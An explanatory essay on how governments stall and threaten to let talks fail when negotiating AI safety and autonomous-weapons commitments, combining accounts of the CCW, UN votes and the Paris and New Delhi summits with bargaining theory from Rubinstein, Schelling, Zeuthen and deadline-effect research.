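# Stalling and brinkmanship in multilateral negotiations over AI safety commitments

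## Who negotiates AI safety commitments, and under what rules

On 16 November 2026, delegates from the member states of a UN arms treaty met in Geneva to decide whether to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They did not reach the subject that day. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, though its delegate promised "full, positive and constructive support". The conference could not adopt an agenda without Russia's assent. The Straits Times, in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, reported that proceedings stopped before noon. Six hours later, the Swiss president of the conference was still trying to resolve the dispute in closed consultations.

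The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It has 128 parties, and they take a decision only when none of them objects. Moscow's complaint, according to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026), was that the EU had behaved irresponsibly. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. Whatever the motive, the dispute cost the conference most of the first of its five days, and it concerned who could sit in the room. (The parties did agree in the end, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported, on two years of work toward a text whose legal force they left open.)

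Governments also negotiate over AI at the UN General Assembly, at a series of international AI summits, inside the European Union, and in direct talks between the United States and China. The proposed commitments range from a ban on certain weapons to a promise to telephone the other side when something goes wrong. In any of these talks, a government may gain by slowing the work or threatening to let it fail. How much it can gain depends a good deal on how the forum drafts texts and makes decisions.

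### How a multilateral text is made

Negotiations among many states usually start with a mandate, an agreed instruction that sets out what the negotiating body may discuss or produce, and by when. In 2023 the CCW's parties gave a group of government experts a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). In diplomacy, an "instrument" is any agreed text, binding or not, so leaving its nature open lets supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft. The group's report was due at the November 2026 conference.

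Delegates fight hard over mandates because they can use a mandate to rule a topic out. In the CCW, for example, the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) require that if a delegate questions the conference's competence to discuss a matter, the conference must settle that question first.

The next step is a draft, normally written by the chair. Drafting gives the chair real influence, since any text that nobody challenges stays in. The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that changed from one round to the next. According to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, he planned to skip the general debate at the March 2026 session, take comments on the text box by box, and then ask delegations to work only on the points where they diverged. He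 also urged them not to suggest new ideas.

When delegations challenge a passage, the drafters put the disputed words in square brackets to show that the choice is still open. In the invented example "States [shall] [should] test such systems before use", "shall" creates a duty and "should" gives advice. A delegation can easily add brackets, but removing them takes agreement, and the text is ready only when none remain. Even a single verb can be disputed. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations refused to have "negotiate" in the new mandate in November 2026, and the parties settled on "develop".

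Much of this bargaining happens in private. Under the 2006 draft rules, the full conference meets in public unless it decides otherwise, "for instance for the negotiation of proposals", and working groups generally meet in private. Diplomats find it easier to drop a demand without an audience, but outsiders then cannot see who is delaying the talks, which is one reason disputes over observers matter.

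Adoption is the last step. During the expert group's final session, the chair e-mailed the draft report in the morning, gave an overview and then proposed a first reading of its sections, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later United Nations (2026) transcript.

Adopting a treaty text binds no one until governments join the treaty. The CCW gives states more choice than most treaties, because its specific rules are in separate protocols and a joining state can choose which to accept, as long as it accepts at least two. The treaty text, in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004), also provides that a protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it. Russia or the United States could therefore let a protocol on autonomous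 weapons pass and never join it. A government that blocks one anyway is presumably worried about something other than its own legal duties, most likely that other states and its own critics would hold it to the protocol's standard.

### Who can stop a decision

The main forums differ most in what a single unwilling government can do.

| Forum | How it decides | What one unwilling government can do |
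|---|---|---|
| CCW | Consensus of the parties | Stop any decision, including the agenda |
| UN General Assembly | Vote of the 193 member states | Vote against, and lose |
| AI summits | Each government signs or declines | Withhold its own signature |
| EU institutions | Weighted vote of national governments, and a majority in the European Parliament | Look for allies to form a blocking minority |
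| US–China talks | Both governments must agree | End the matter |

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects, so a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. The CCW's use of consensus rests on habit as much as on law. For the method of decision, the 2006 draft rules only refer the conference to an article of the convention. United Nations papers for the 2001 review conference include a statement, prepared for the president to read out, that the parties had always worked by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. The parties still decide by consensus, which gives each of the 128 a veto.

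Russia has no such power in New York. In October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it. An earlier resolution, in December 2024, passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch noted in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025). But such resolutions are recommendations, so the states that own the technology can ignore them.

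Voluntary signature is another way to avoid the veto. The host of an AI summit circulates a declaration, and each government decides whether to sign. No government can stop the others from signing, though a host who badly wants a particular signature may weaken the text to get it. Rival powers can also use this method to gather separate groups of partners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on supply chains for chips and AI, and 29 countries that had signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

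The European Union is the exception because its institutions make binding law by majority vote. Most legislation, including the AI Act, needs the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population in the Council, the body of national governments. The elected Parliament must approve the same text. Blocking a proposal in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the population.

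The United States and China have hardly any procedure for negotiating AI safety commitments. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about AI in November, which they announced in separate statements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quoted President Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Discussing test methods would not limit what either country may build.

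### What each side gets without a deal

Whether a veto or a walkout frightens anyone depends on the no-agreement outcome: what each party gets if the talks end without a deal.

Suppose states A and B are discussing a pact under which inspectors would check their largest AI projects. The pact would be worth 100 units to the two together, in accidents avoided and suspicion reduced. They can divide those units by deciding who accepts more inspections and who pays. Without a pact, A's position is worth 30 and B's is worth 10. A will therefore refuse any deal that gives it less than 30, and B will refuse any deal that gives A more than 90, because B would then get less than 10. The deals that give A between 30 and 90 make up the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to its no-agreement outcome. The surplus, or what the two gain together by agreeing, is 100 − 30 − 10 = 60.

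If A pulls ahead in the technology and comes to value having no pact at 50, the range shrinks to between 50 and 90, and A can expect better terms without making any new argument. If A comes to value having no pact at 95, the two sides together need at least 105 units from a pact worth 100. The range is then empty, and even skilled negotiators can't find a deal that both sides prefer to having no pact.

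Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that there are almost no enforceable limits that both the United States and China would accept. In their account, the United States has no incentive to accept international constraints because it hosts many of the leading companies and can regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model). They wrote this in March, and the September agreement suggests that the two countries can agree on small things such as an incident channel. But their diagnosis still looks right for enforceable limits, judging by Trump's reasoning in September that the United States leads by at least a year and has no wish to open up.

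### Why delay is a puzzle

If the range is not empty, both sides should agree on how to divide the 60 units without haggling, under quite natural assumptions. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1982 in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*.

In his model, two parties take turns proposing how to split a surplus. If the responder refuses, a round passes and the responder makes the next proposal. A unit of surplus that arrives one round later is worth only d today, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for both parties. Each party knows everything about the other.

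Call the proposer's share x. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round and can expect x then, which is worth dx now. The proposer must therefore offer dx, has no reason to offer more, and keeps 1 − dx. So x = 1 − dx, which gives

x = 1/(1 + d).

The responder accepts at once because it could not do better by refusing. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome when both parties act rationally at every stage. With d = 0.9 and the surplus of 60, A as first proposer gets 31.6 on top of its 30, and B gets 28.4 on top of its 10. If both are more impatient, with d = 0.5, the first proposer's advantage grows and the split is 40 to 20. As d approaches 1, the split approaches half and half.

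Patience matters more than proposing first. If A is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95 to B's 0.9, a longer version of the same calculation gives A about 69 per cent of the surplus when it proposes first and about 66 per cent when it proposes second. Delay benefits neither side. Ten rounds of argument at d = 0.9 would shrink the surplus from 60 to 21, a loss both sides could have foreseen.

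Real talks look nothing like this. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong, and several could be.

One assumption is that each side knows the other's position. But B may not know whether A values the no-agreement outcome at 50 or values it at 30 and is bluffing. A's claims are weak evidence because A would make them in either case. Holding out is more convincing because a state with a poor alternative loses more by doing so. Mistrust can also undermine the offer itself. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to restrict a capability as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

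Public commitments can also make talks fail. In Rubinstein's model, a party can always accept a good offer, but a president who has publicly sworn never to take less than 70 may be unable to. If the other side's leader has sworn to get at least 40, the two promises add up to 110, more than the 100 being divided, and talks fail even though many deals lay within the bargaining range.

If two sides facing a deadline lose little by waiting until the last night, neither has much reason to concede earlier. If both wait, they may run out of time by accident.

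The two-party result does not extend to larger negotiations in which every party has a veto, such as those in the CCW, which has 128 parties. The economist Avner Shaked showed that when three parties must all agree, almost any division can be a rational outcome once d is above one half. In theory, then, each party has little reason to rule out getting its favourite division.

### Brinkmanship and stalling

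Rubinstein also assumed that delay hurts everybody, but it may not hurt a state that is building the weapon under discussion. This possibility distinguishes stalling from brinkmanship. Brinkmanship means raising the risk that talks will collapse, which would hurt everyone, to make others concede. A government that does this wants a deal on better terms, and its threat works only if the others fear failure and believe it might happen. Stalling means deliberately using up negotiating time, either to wear the others down or because delay is itself the aim. It requires no threat, and a government can do it politely for years.

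One party may stall and practise brinkmanship at the same time, even with a single objection. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting only if the others restricted the role of observers. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, wrote that Russia "took the conference hostage", and the parties ended up meeting informally. Making the veto conditional was brinkmanship, since the other states could get their formal meeting by conceding. But the argument over the concession also took up time, and a government in no hurry for new rules gains from the delay whether or not the others concede. It does not have to decide beforehand whether it wants the concession or the delay, and the other delegations may be unable to tell which it wants.

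## Threatening to let the talks fail

A threat to let the talks fail is hard to make credible, because collapse would also hurt the party making the threat, and the others can expect that party to give in. Economists and strategists have studied this problem since the 1950s, often with nuclear war in mind. Most of their reasoning also applies to treaty talks, although failed talks are far less final than a war.

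### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves, both crash. Two governments with incompatible demands over a treaty are in a similar position, since each can hold out or give way. The table gives an invented case, with government A's payoff first and government B's second.

| | B gives way | B holds out |
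|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 8, 8 | 6, 10 |
| A holds out | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

A should give way if B holds out, because 6 is better than 0, and hold out for 10 if B gives way. The two outcomes in which one side holds out and the other gives way are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. In a third equilibrium, for sides that cannot predict each other, each holds out with a probability of one quarter. Each side then has an expected payoff of 7.5, and the talks collapse one time in sixteen.

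These payoffs favour neither A nor B, so the winner depends on what each believes about the other. If A can convince B that it will hold out, B's best reply is to give way. But A wants B to believe this whether or not it is true.

### Binding oneself

One solution is for A to remove its own option of giving way. Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up its freedom to concede. In the table, this deletes the row in which A gives way, so B must choose between 6 and 0 and takes 6. A driver can make the same commitment by pulling off the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window, but the other driver must see this in time to swerve.

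Governments seldom have so final a way to commit themselves. Instead, they use commitment tactics, which bind them publicly or legally to a position so that conceding becomes damaging or impossible. Schelling gave the example of an American administration that negotiates under a law fixing its position. Its partners know that it can't move without going back to Congress. They would press much harder on an administration free to take the best deal on offer.

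A public promise to hold out usually just makes conceding less attractive, and the loss from breaking it has to be large to make the threat credible. Suppose A's leader would lose 3 units of standing at home by breaking the promise. Giving way to a stubborn B is then worth 6 − 3 = 3, which is still better than the 0 from collapse, so B can ignore the promise. If the loss is 7, giving way is worth −1, and A would prefer collapse. For most red lines that leaders announce in speeches, the loss is probably too small to make the threat credible.

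Daniel Ellsberg's 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (published in 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. The last two are awkward for a government that also wants others to trust it to keep agreements.

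### Leaving something to chance

A government that can't bind itself to carry out a threat can still threaten to create a risk. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his later illustration of two climbers roped together and arguing at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since that would kill both. But one can move about near the edge, where a slip is possible, and the other may give in to make it stop.

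A delegation can threaten to let the talks fail by walking out two days before the end of a session. It may fully intend to return, but ministers may fly home before it does, and another government may be insulted and withdraw an offer. The threat is believable because the delegation does not fully control what follows. If it could always rescue the talks at the last moment, the other side would wait for it to do so.

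Historians disagree about how often events escape control in this way. A contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* points out that Schelling's nuclear strategy depends on a strong possibility of inadvertent war. Talks can probably fail by accident more easily than wars can start by accident, if only because talks have a closing date, but governments can restart them the following year.

### How much risk a party will accept

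Suppose both sides have stated their demands, so that conceding means accepting the other side's terms. For B, let conceding be worth a, winning b and breakdown d, with b the largest and d the smallest. If B holds out and the chance of breakdown is p, it expects

(1 − p)b + pd.

Holding out is the better choice as long as this exceeds a. Rearranging, B will hold out whenever p is below

p* = (b − a)/(b − d).

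A party's critical risk, p*, is the highest probability of breakdown it will accept rather than concede. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen used the idea in 1930 to analyse wage disputes, and Ellsberg applied it to threats and ultimatums.

In the table, b = 10, a = 6 and d = 0, so p* = 4/10 = 0.4. B will hold out at a 30 per cent risk of collapse and concede at 50 per cent. If B has a fallback that makes breakdown worth 5, perhaps a group of friendly countries with which it can write its own rules, its critical risk rises to 4/5 = 0.8, even though its demand and A's offer are unchanged. Other things being equal, the party that failure hurts least will tolerate a greater risk of collapse. A can weaken B's resistance by improving its offer. If conceding is worth 8 to B and breakdown is again worth 0, the critical risk falls to 0.2.

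Zeuthen thought that the party with the lower critical risk would make the next concession, and this rule does not always favour the side with the better fallback. The pact is worth 100 units, and without a deal A gets 30 and B gets 10. Suppose A demands 85 and offers B 15, while B demands 55 and offers A 45. A's critical risk is (85 − 45)/(85 − 30), or about 0.73, and B's is (55 − 15)/(55 − 10), or about 0.89. A has to concede first because its offer gives B only 5 units more than B would get if the talks failed. Further concessions under the same rule lead to 60 for A and 40 for B, an equal split of the surplus.

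The formula does not specify p. For B, p is the chance that A will really hold out, which depends on A's critical risk and on A's guess about B.

A may also find a 40 per cent risk too frightening to create when the time comes. Michael Schwarz and Konstantin Sonin showed in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2008) how a threatener that cannot commit itself can get round this. In their model, a potential aggressor demands payments from a weaker party, and war would hurt both. The aggressor cannot credibly threaten war outright, but it can credibly threaten an action that has a small probability of leading to war, because the expected harm to itself from one such action is small compared with the payments it hopes to secure. It can repeat the action after each refusal. The weaker party does best to pay in a steady stream, since an aggressor that had received one large payment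 could come back for more.

The same thing can happen in treaty talks, where a step might be a cancelled meeting or a reopened paragraph. If winning is worth 10 to A and breakdown 0, a step with a 5 per cent risk of collapse lowers A's expected value by at most 0.5. Ten such steps carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, but neither side ever has to decide to run a risk that large. Risks already survived don't count in the next decision. If each side keeps believing that the other is about to give up, both may go well past the point where they would have settled if they had seen the whole risk at the start.

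### When both sides commit

Schelling's tactic works best for a side that uses it alone. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford studied what happens when both sides can use it. His two bargainers decide at the same moment whether to commit themselves to a demand, and each learns only afterwards how hard it would be to back down. If the demands are incompatible and both find it too hard to back down, the talks fail, even though both bargainers were rational and could have reached a deal that benefited them. Each took the risk because the other might have been able to back down easily.

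In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen model negotiations in which an attempt to commit slightly reduces a bargainer's payoff and succeeds with probability q. When q is below 1, ruling out, step by step, the choices that no rational bargainer would make leaves only the outcome in which both sides try to commit. The talks then fail with probability q², the chance that both attempts succeed.

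An example with a surplus of 60 shows why each side has reason to keep trying to commit. In this example q is 0.5, the small cost of trying is ignored, and two uncommitted sides would split the surplus equally. If both try to commit to taking everything, there is a 25 per cent chance that both succeed and the talks fail, a 50 per cent chance that only one succeeds and takes the 60, and a 25 per cent chance that neither succeeds and they split it. Each side therefore expects 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 22.5, which is less than the 30 each would get if nobody tried. But if only A holds back, A expects just 15, because B takes everything half the time. If B holds back, A can raise its expected share from 30 to 45 by trying. A therefore does better by trying to commit whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

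The more reliable the two sides' commitments are, the more likely the talks are to fail. If each side's commitment has a 90 per cent chance of holding (q = 0.9), both hold and the talks fail 81 per cent of the time. This is a fairly strong argument for keeping red lines out of public speeches, but each side would want the other to do so first.

### Legislatures as a source of commitment

Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at one level, and each must win approval for the result from a legislature, a party or the public at the other. He called the set of deals that would win approval at home a "win-set". A negotiator with a small win-set can truthfully tell the other side that a worse deal would never pass. But if both win-sets are small, they may not overlap, in which case no deal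 would win approval on both sides.

The voting rule in each country's legislature can determine whether any deal is possible. In the earlier example of a pact worth 100, suppose the smallest share that A's legislators would accept for their country is spread evenly from 30 to 80, and the smallest share that B's would accept is spread evenly from 10 to 60. If both legislatures need a simple majority, A must get about 55 and B about 35, so any deal that gives A between 55 and 65 can pass. If both need two thirds, A must get about 63 and B about 43, which is more than the 100 available, so no deal can pass in both countries.

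US treaties need the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Putnam thought the American separation of powers strengthens the country's negotiators but reduces the room for cooperation. Foreign governments can check this constraint by counting votes, which makes it more believable than a minister's word. Negotiators still have reason to exaggerate opposition at home. A leader may also sign in good faith and then lose the vote, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

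### Bluffs and accidents

Most threats come without proof. With a critical risk of 0.4, B should hold out if it thinks fewer than 40 per cent of such threats are genuine. Suppose 100 governments are in A's position and 20 of them really cannot back down. If all 100 make the threat, B can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 by holding out and 6 by conceding, so it holds out. If only 30 of the 80 that could back down make the threat, 20 of the 50 threats are genuine and B no longer gains by holding out. A few governments with real constraints can therefore make it possible for a limited number of others to bluff successfully.

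Reputation complicates the choice because the same governments will negotiate again. If a government backs down now, its next threat will be less credible, which gives it a reason to hold out (game theorists have modelled reputations for stubbornness). But if it walks out too often, the others may stop trying to draft text it would accept.

Talks can collapse without anyone intending it when one side misjudges the other's fallback. Suppose A believes that breakdown is worth 0 to B, when it is actually worth 5. A creates a 50 per cent risk of breakdown, expecting B to concede at any risk above 40 per cent. But B's critical risk, the highest it will accept before conceding, is 80 per cent, so it holds out and the talks have an even chance of collapsing.

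### The refusals in Paris

Governments have no veto at the AI summits, so an unwilling government can only threaten not to sign the declaration. Its refusal hurts the host most if that government is a leader in AI.

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, produced a declaration on the risks of advanced AI that both the United States and China joined. France and India co-chaired the third, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a French draft dated 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office. The draft was titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", and Transformer judged that American officials were unlikely to sign it. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, said that if they did not sign, Britain should strongly consider not signing either.

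France had little freedom to rewrite the text by the time leaders arrived. The EU's member states had finished approving it on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Changing the wording on a disputed point could have meant asking 27 governments to approve the text again. The approval resembled the kind of commitment Schelling described, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

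The United States did not sign the Paris summit declaration and gave no immediate reason, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. The Times's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reported that Washington had pushed to remove language about inclusive and sustainable AI and about international frameworks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, cited another Times report that the Americans had stipulated no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. In his summit speech, Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation in general. A commentary in Worldcrunch concluded that the disagreement was more about worldview than wording. If so, no edit acceptable to France would have persuaded the United States to sign.

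Britain gave different reasons. Its government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Britain's public complaint was therefore that the text said too little, whereas Washington reportedly wanted wording removed. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* also described the two countries' reasons as very different.

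British ministers were vague about what would have satisfied them. In March Feryal Clark, a technology minister, said that Britain had worked hard on the text but could not reach agreement on all parts of it (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted removed, and Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised to write to her with the details (UK Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July Baroness Twycross (2025), also a minister, repeated the original explanation in a letter to another peer and named no words. Sustainability itself can't have been the obstacle, since Britain signed a separate agreement on it at the same summit.

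Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. heise's *AI summit in Paris* relayed reports that London saw little point in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation. A Downing Street spokesman told reporters, "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also doubts the American explanation and points to British domestic politics instead.

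The disputed wording survived whatever pressure Washington applied. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) kept its title, an observatory on AI's energy use, and several references to UN bodies and agreements. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the January draft, and the summit's French chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed such risks as science fiction. The omission therefore does not need American pressure to explain it. The version of the *Statement* that the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated on 7 February differs from the final one in only one sentence, apart from footnotes and the number of participating countries. That sentence concerns mapping AI governance, and the final text restored its January wording. France published the statement with the support of 57 countries,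 including China.

### What the governments signed in New Delhi

A year later, the United States and Britain both signed the declaration from the next summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. India's government held back the declaration for a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The final list of signatories from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, including China and Russia, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

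The wording of the New Delhi declaration was much easier for Washington to accept. It does not mention the United Nations or use the words "safety", "inclusive" or "sustainable", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. On risk, it notes that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It mentions AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but its remedy is efficiency. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts the references to AI safety in the four summit declarations: 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi.

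Washington had not changed its general position. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) made this rejection a theme of the visit. Observers read the signature in two ways, and both could be right. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that it might reveal some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, took it as proof that the agenda suited AI companies.

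### Did the refusals move the text?

US pressure does not seem to have worked in Paris. The United States probably did bargain over the wording beforehand, if the newspaper reports are accurate, but France kept the wording and the United States did not sign. A source close to the organisers had expected the refusal, according to PYMNTS. It is also doubtful that Washington was practising brinkmanship, since it may have had nothing to lose if the talks failed. If a government values staying out as much as signing the host's text, then d equals a and its critical risk is 1, so no threat of failure will make it concede.

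New Delhi is harder to judge. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) says that parts of the declaration appear to have been softened under external pressure. It gives two examples. The word "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Modi's own speech, is missing, and a proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and tests, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. But the consultancy does not say who applied the pressure or how it knows. Any pressure came early, and nobody won these changes by walking out on the last night, because the draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is nearly word for word the final text and already has the new name.

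India also had its own reasons to want a softer text. It had organised the summit around access to AI and economic development, and could drop contested language on safety with little harm to that agenda. It also wanted American investment and technology. During the summit it signed a bilateral AI declaration with the United States and joined Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on supply chains. The United States may have signed the summit text partly in return for these commitments.

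Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish a threat from a plain refusal. The most direct would be a message in which the United States offered to sign if India removed particular words. The drafts from before 10 February, with the delegations' written comments, would show whether stronger wording was changed after an American objection or had never been included. Testimony that the United States would have signed the stronger text rather than stay out would show that it took a real risk by threatening not to sign.

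Britain signed the New Delhi text, although it has even less on global governance than the Paris one and its language on security is thin. Britain may have changed its mind during the year, but it seems likelier that US support mattered more to it than it had admitted in Paris.

India, the host, had most likely learned from the Paris summit what the United States would refuse and drafted the text accordingly, which it could have done without a threat.

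## Deadlines and last-minute demands

India had its summit text almost finished before the leaders arrived in New Delhi. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, by contrast, spent three years on a text and cut important parts of it in the group's last hours in September 2026. In many kinds of bargaining, agreements and failures cluster just before a deadline. Economists call this the deadline effect. Some of it is ordinary procrastination, but a party can also gain by holding back an offer or a demand until the others have no time left to answer it.

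### The last offer

The ultimatum game is the simplest model of a last-minute demand. One player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or ends the game with no deal. In the earlier example of a pact worth 100, A gets 30 without a deal and B gets 10. If A makes a proposal too late for B to make a counteroffer, B can only choose between A's offer and 10. In theory, B accepts 11 and A keeps 89.

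The last proposer keeps most of this advantage even if the other side proposes first. Suppose B makes a proposal, and A can refuse it and make the final one. If A refuses, it can get nearly the whole surplus of 60 one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 54 now, so B has to offer A 54 and keeps 6. In Rubinstein's model, which has no deadline, the same two parties split the surplus almost equally.

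People often refuse ultimatums even when they would gain by accepting. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Later experiments have generally found that proposers offer around 40 per cent of the money and that responders often refuse offers below 20 per cent, although refusing leaves both players with nothing. Governments also resent ultimatums, so a late demand should work best when it is small compared with what might be lost if it is refused.

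Several small demands can add up to a large one. Suppose a draft is worth 10 to its supporters and having no text is worth 0. A delegation demands a deletion that would reduce the draft's value to them by 0.5. They should refuse only if they think the risk that refusing will collapse the talks is below 5 per cent. If they give in to this demand and to seven more like it, the draft ends up worth 6 to them, and at no point should they have accepted even an 8 per cent risk of collapse to save a passage. If the delegation had demanded all eight deletions together, the supporters should have refused at any risk below 40 per cent.

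If supporters of an agreement refuse a demand with a week left, they will probably need only another meeting, but if they refuse on the last night, they may lose the text. A delegate who receives new wording at ten in the evening may need instructions from a capital where the lawyers are asleep. The wording may also upset a package. If one government accepted a weak paragraph on testing in return for a strong one on human control, a late change to the human control paragraph reopens the one on testing. Nobody has time to renegotiate the trade, but delegates can still accept the change or let the whole agreement fail.

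### Two explanations for waiting

If the last offer is so valuable, both sides will want to make it, and each risks leaving it too late. Suppose A and B are dividing a surplus of 60. If A makes an early offer, B has time to respond and they split the surplus equally. A late offer gets A all 60 if it arrives in time, but has a probability m of missing the deadline. Waiting therefore gives A an expected 60(1 − m), which is more than 30 whenever m is below one half. At m = 0.4, A gains 6 on average by waiting, B loses 30, and the talks fail four times in ten.

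*Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, by Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove (1993), analyzes negotiations in which both sides can stall before a deadline. The two sides take turns making offers. Each can wait during its turn without losing it, but once it sends an offer, a random delay passes before the other side can respond. The main drawback of waiting is the risk of running out of time.

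A player who refuses an offer gets the turn to make one, so it accepts only if the offer is worth at least as much as having the turn. The value of the turn falls toward zero near the deadline, because a new offer will probably not get through. The sender has to guess when its offer will arrive. If the offer arrives sooner than expected, the recipient still has time to make a good counter-offer and may refuse.

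The model therefore predicts silence at first, then offers and refusals, then agreements close to the deadline. Some pairs miss the deadline, although both players are rational and know exactly what the other wants. Neither side gains much on average from waiting, since the expected division is close to equal.

Jack Fanning's *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016) explains late agreement without assuming any delay in sending offers. In his model, each side may be obstinate and never drop its demand, and neither knows whether the other is. Flexible bargainers gain by imitating obstinate ones. The exact time of the deadline is also uncertain, so holding out near the end risks a breakdown.

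Suppose 100 governments make the same demand and 10 of them will never give way. Once half of the other 90 have conceded, those 10 make up about 18 per cent of the 55 still holding out. Once 81 of the 90 have conceded, they make up 53 per cent of the remaining 19. So the longer a government holds out, the more believable its refusal becomes, whether or not it would eventually concede. Conceding early also means losing the chance that the other side will concede first, and waiting does little harm while the deadline is far off. Many concessions therefore come at the last moment, and sometimes neither side makes one.

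Fanning also found that when obstinate types are very rare and each insists on a fixed share, the division approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which here is the same equal split of the surplus that Zeuthen's rule produced. Patience, which mattered so much in Rubinstein's model, does not affect this result.

Ma and Manove predict no serious offers in the early stages of talks, whereas Fanning predicts that both sides will state firm demands and repeat them. Multilateral talks usually look more like Fanning's prediction, with delegations reading out known positions for months. But Ma and Manove's theory better explains why two sides that would both accept a deal may still fail to conclude it in time.

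### Deadlines in the laboratory

*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) reports the best-known experimental test of the tendency to settle just before a deadline. Pairs of anonymous subjects exchanged messages by computer and had roughly ten minutes to divide lottery tickets, which set each one's chance of winning a cash prize. Pairs that ran out of time got nothing. Across the experiments, about two fifths of the agreements came in the last thirty seconds, and about half of those in the last five. Changing the prizes and the information subjects had affected how they split the tickets much more than when they agreed.

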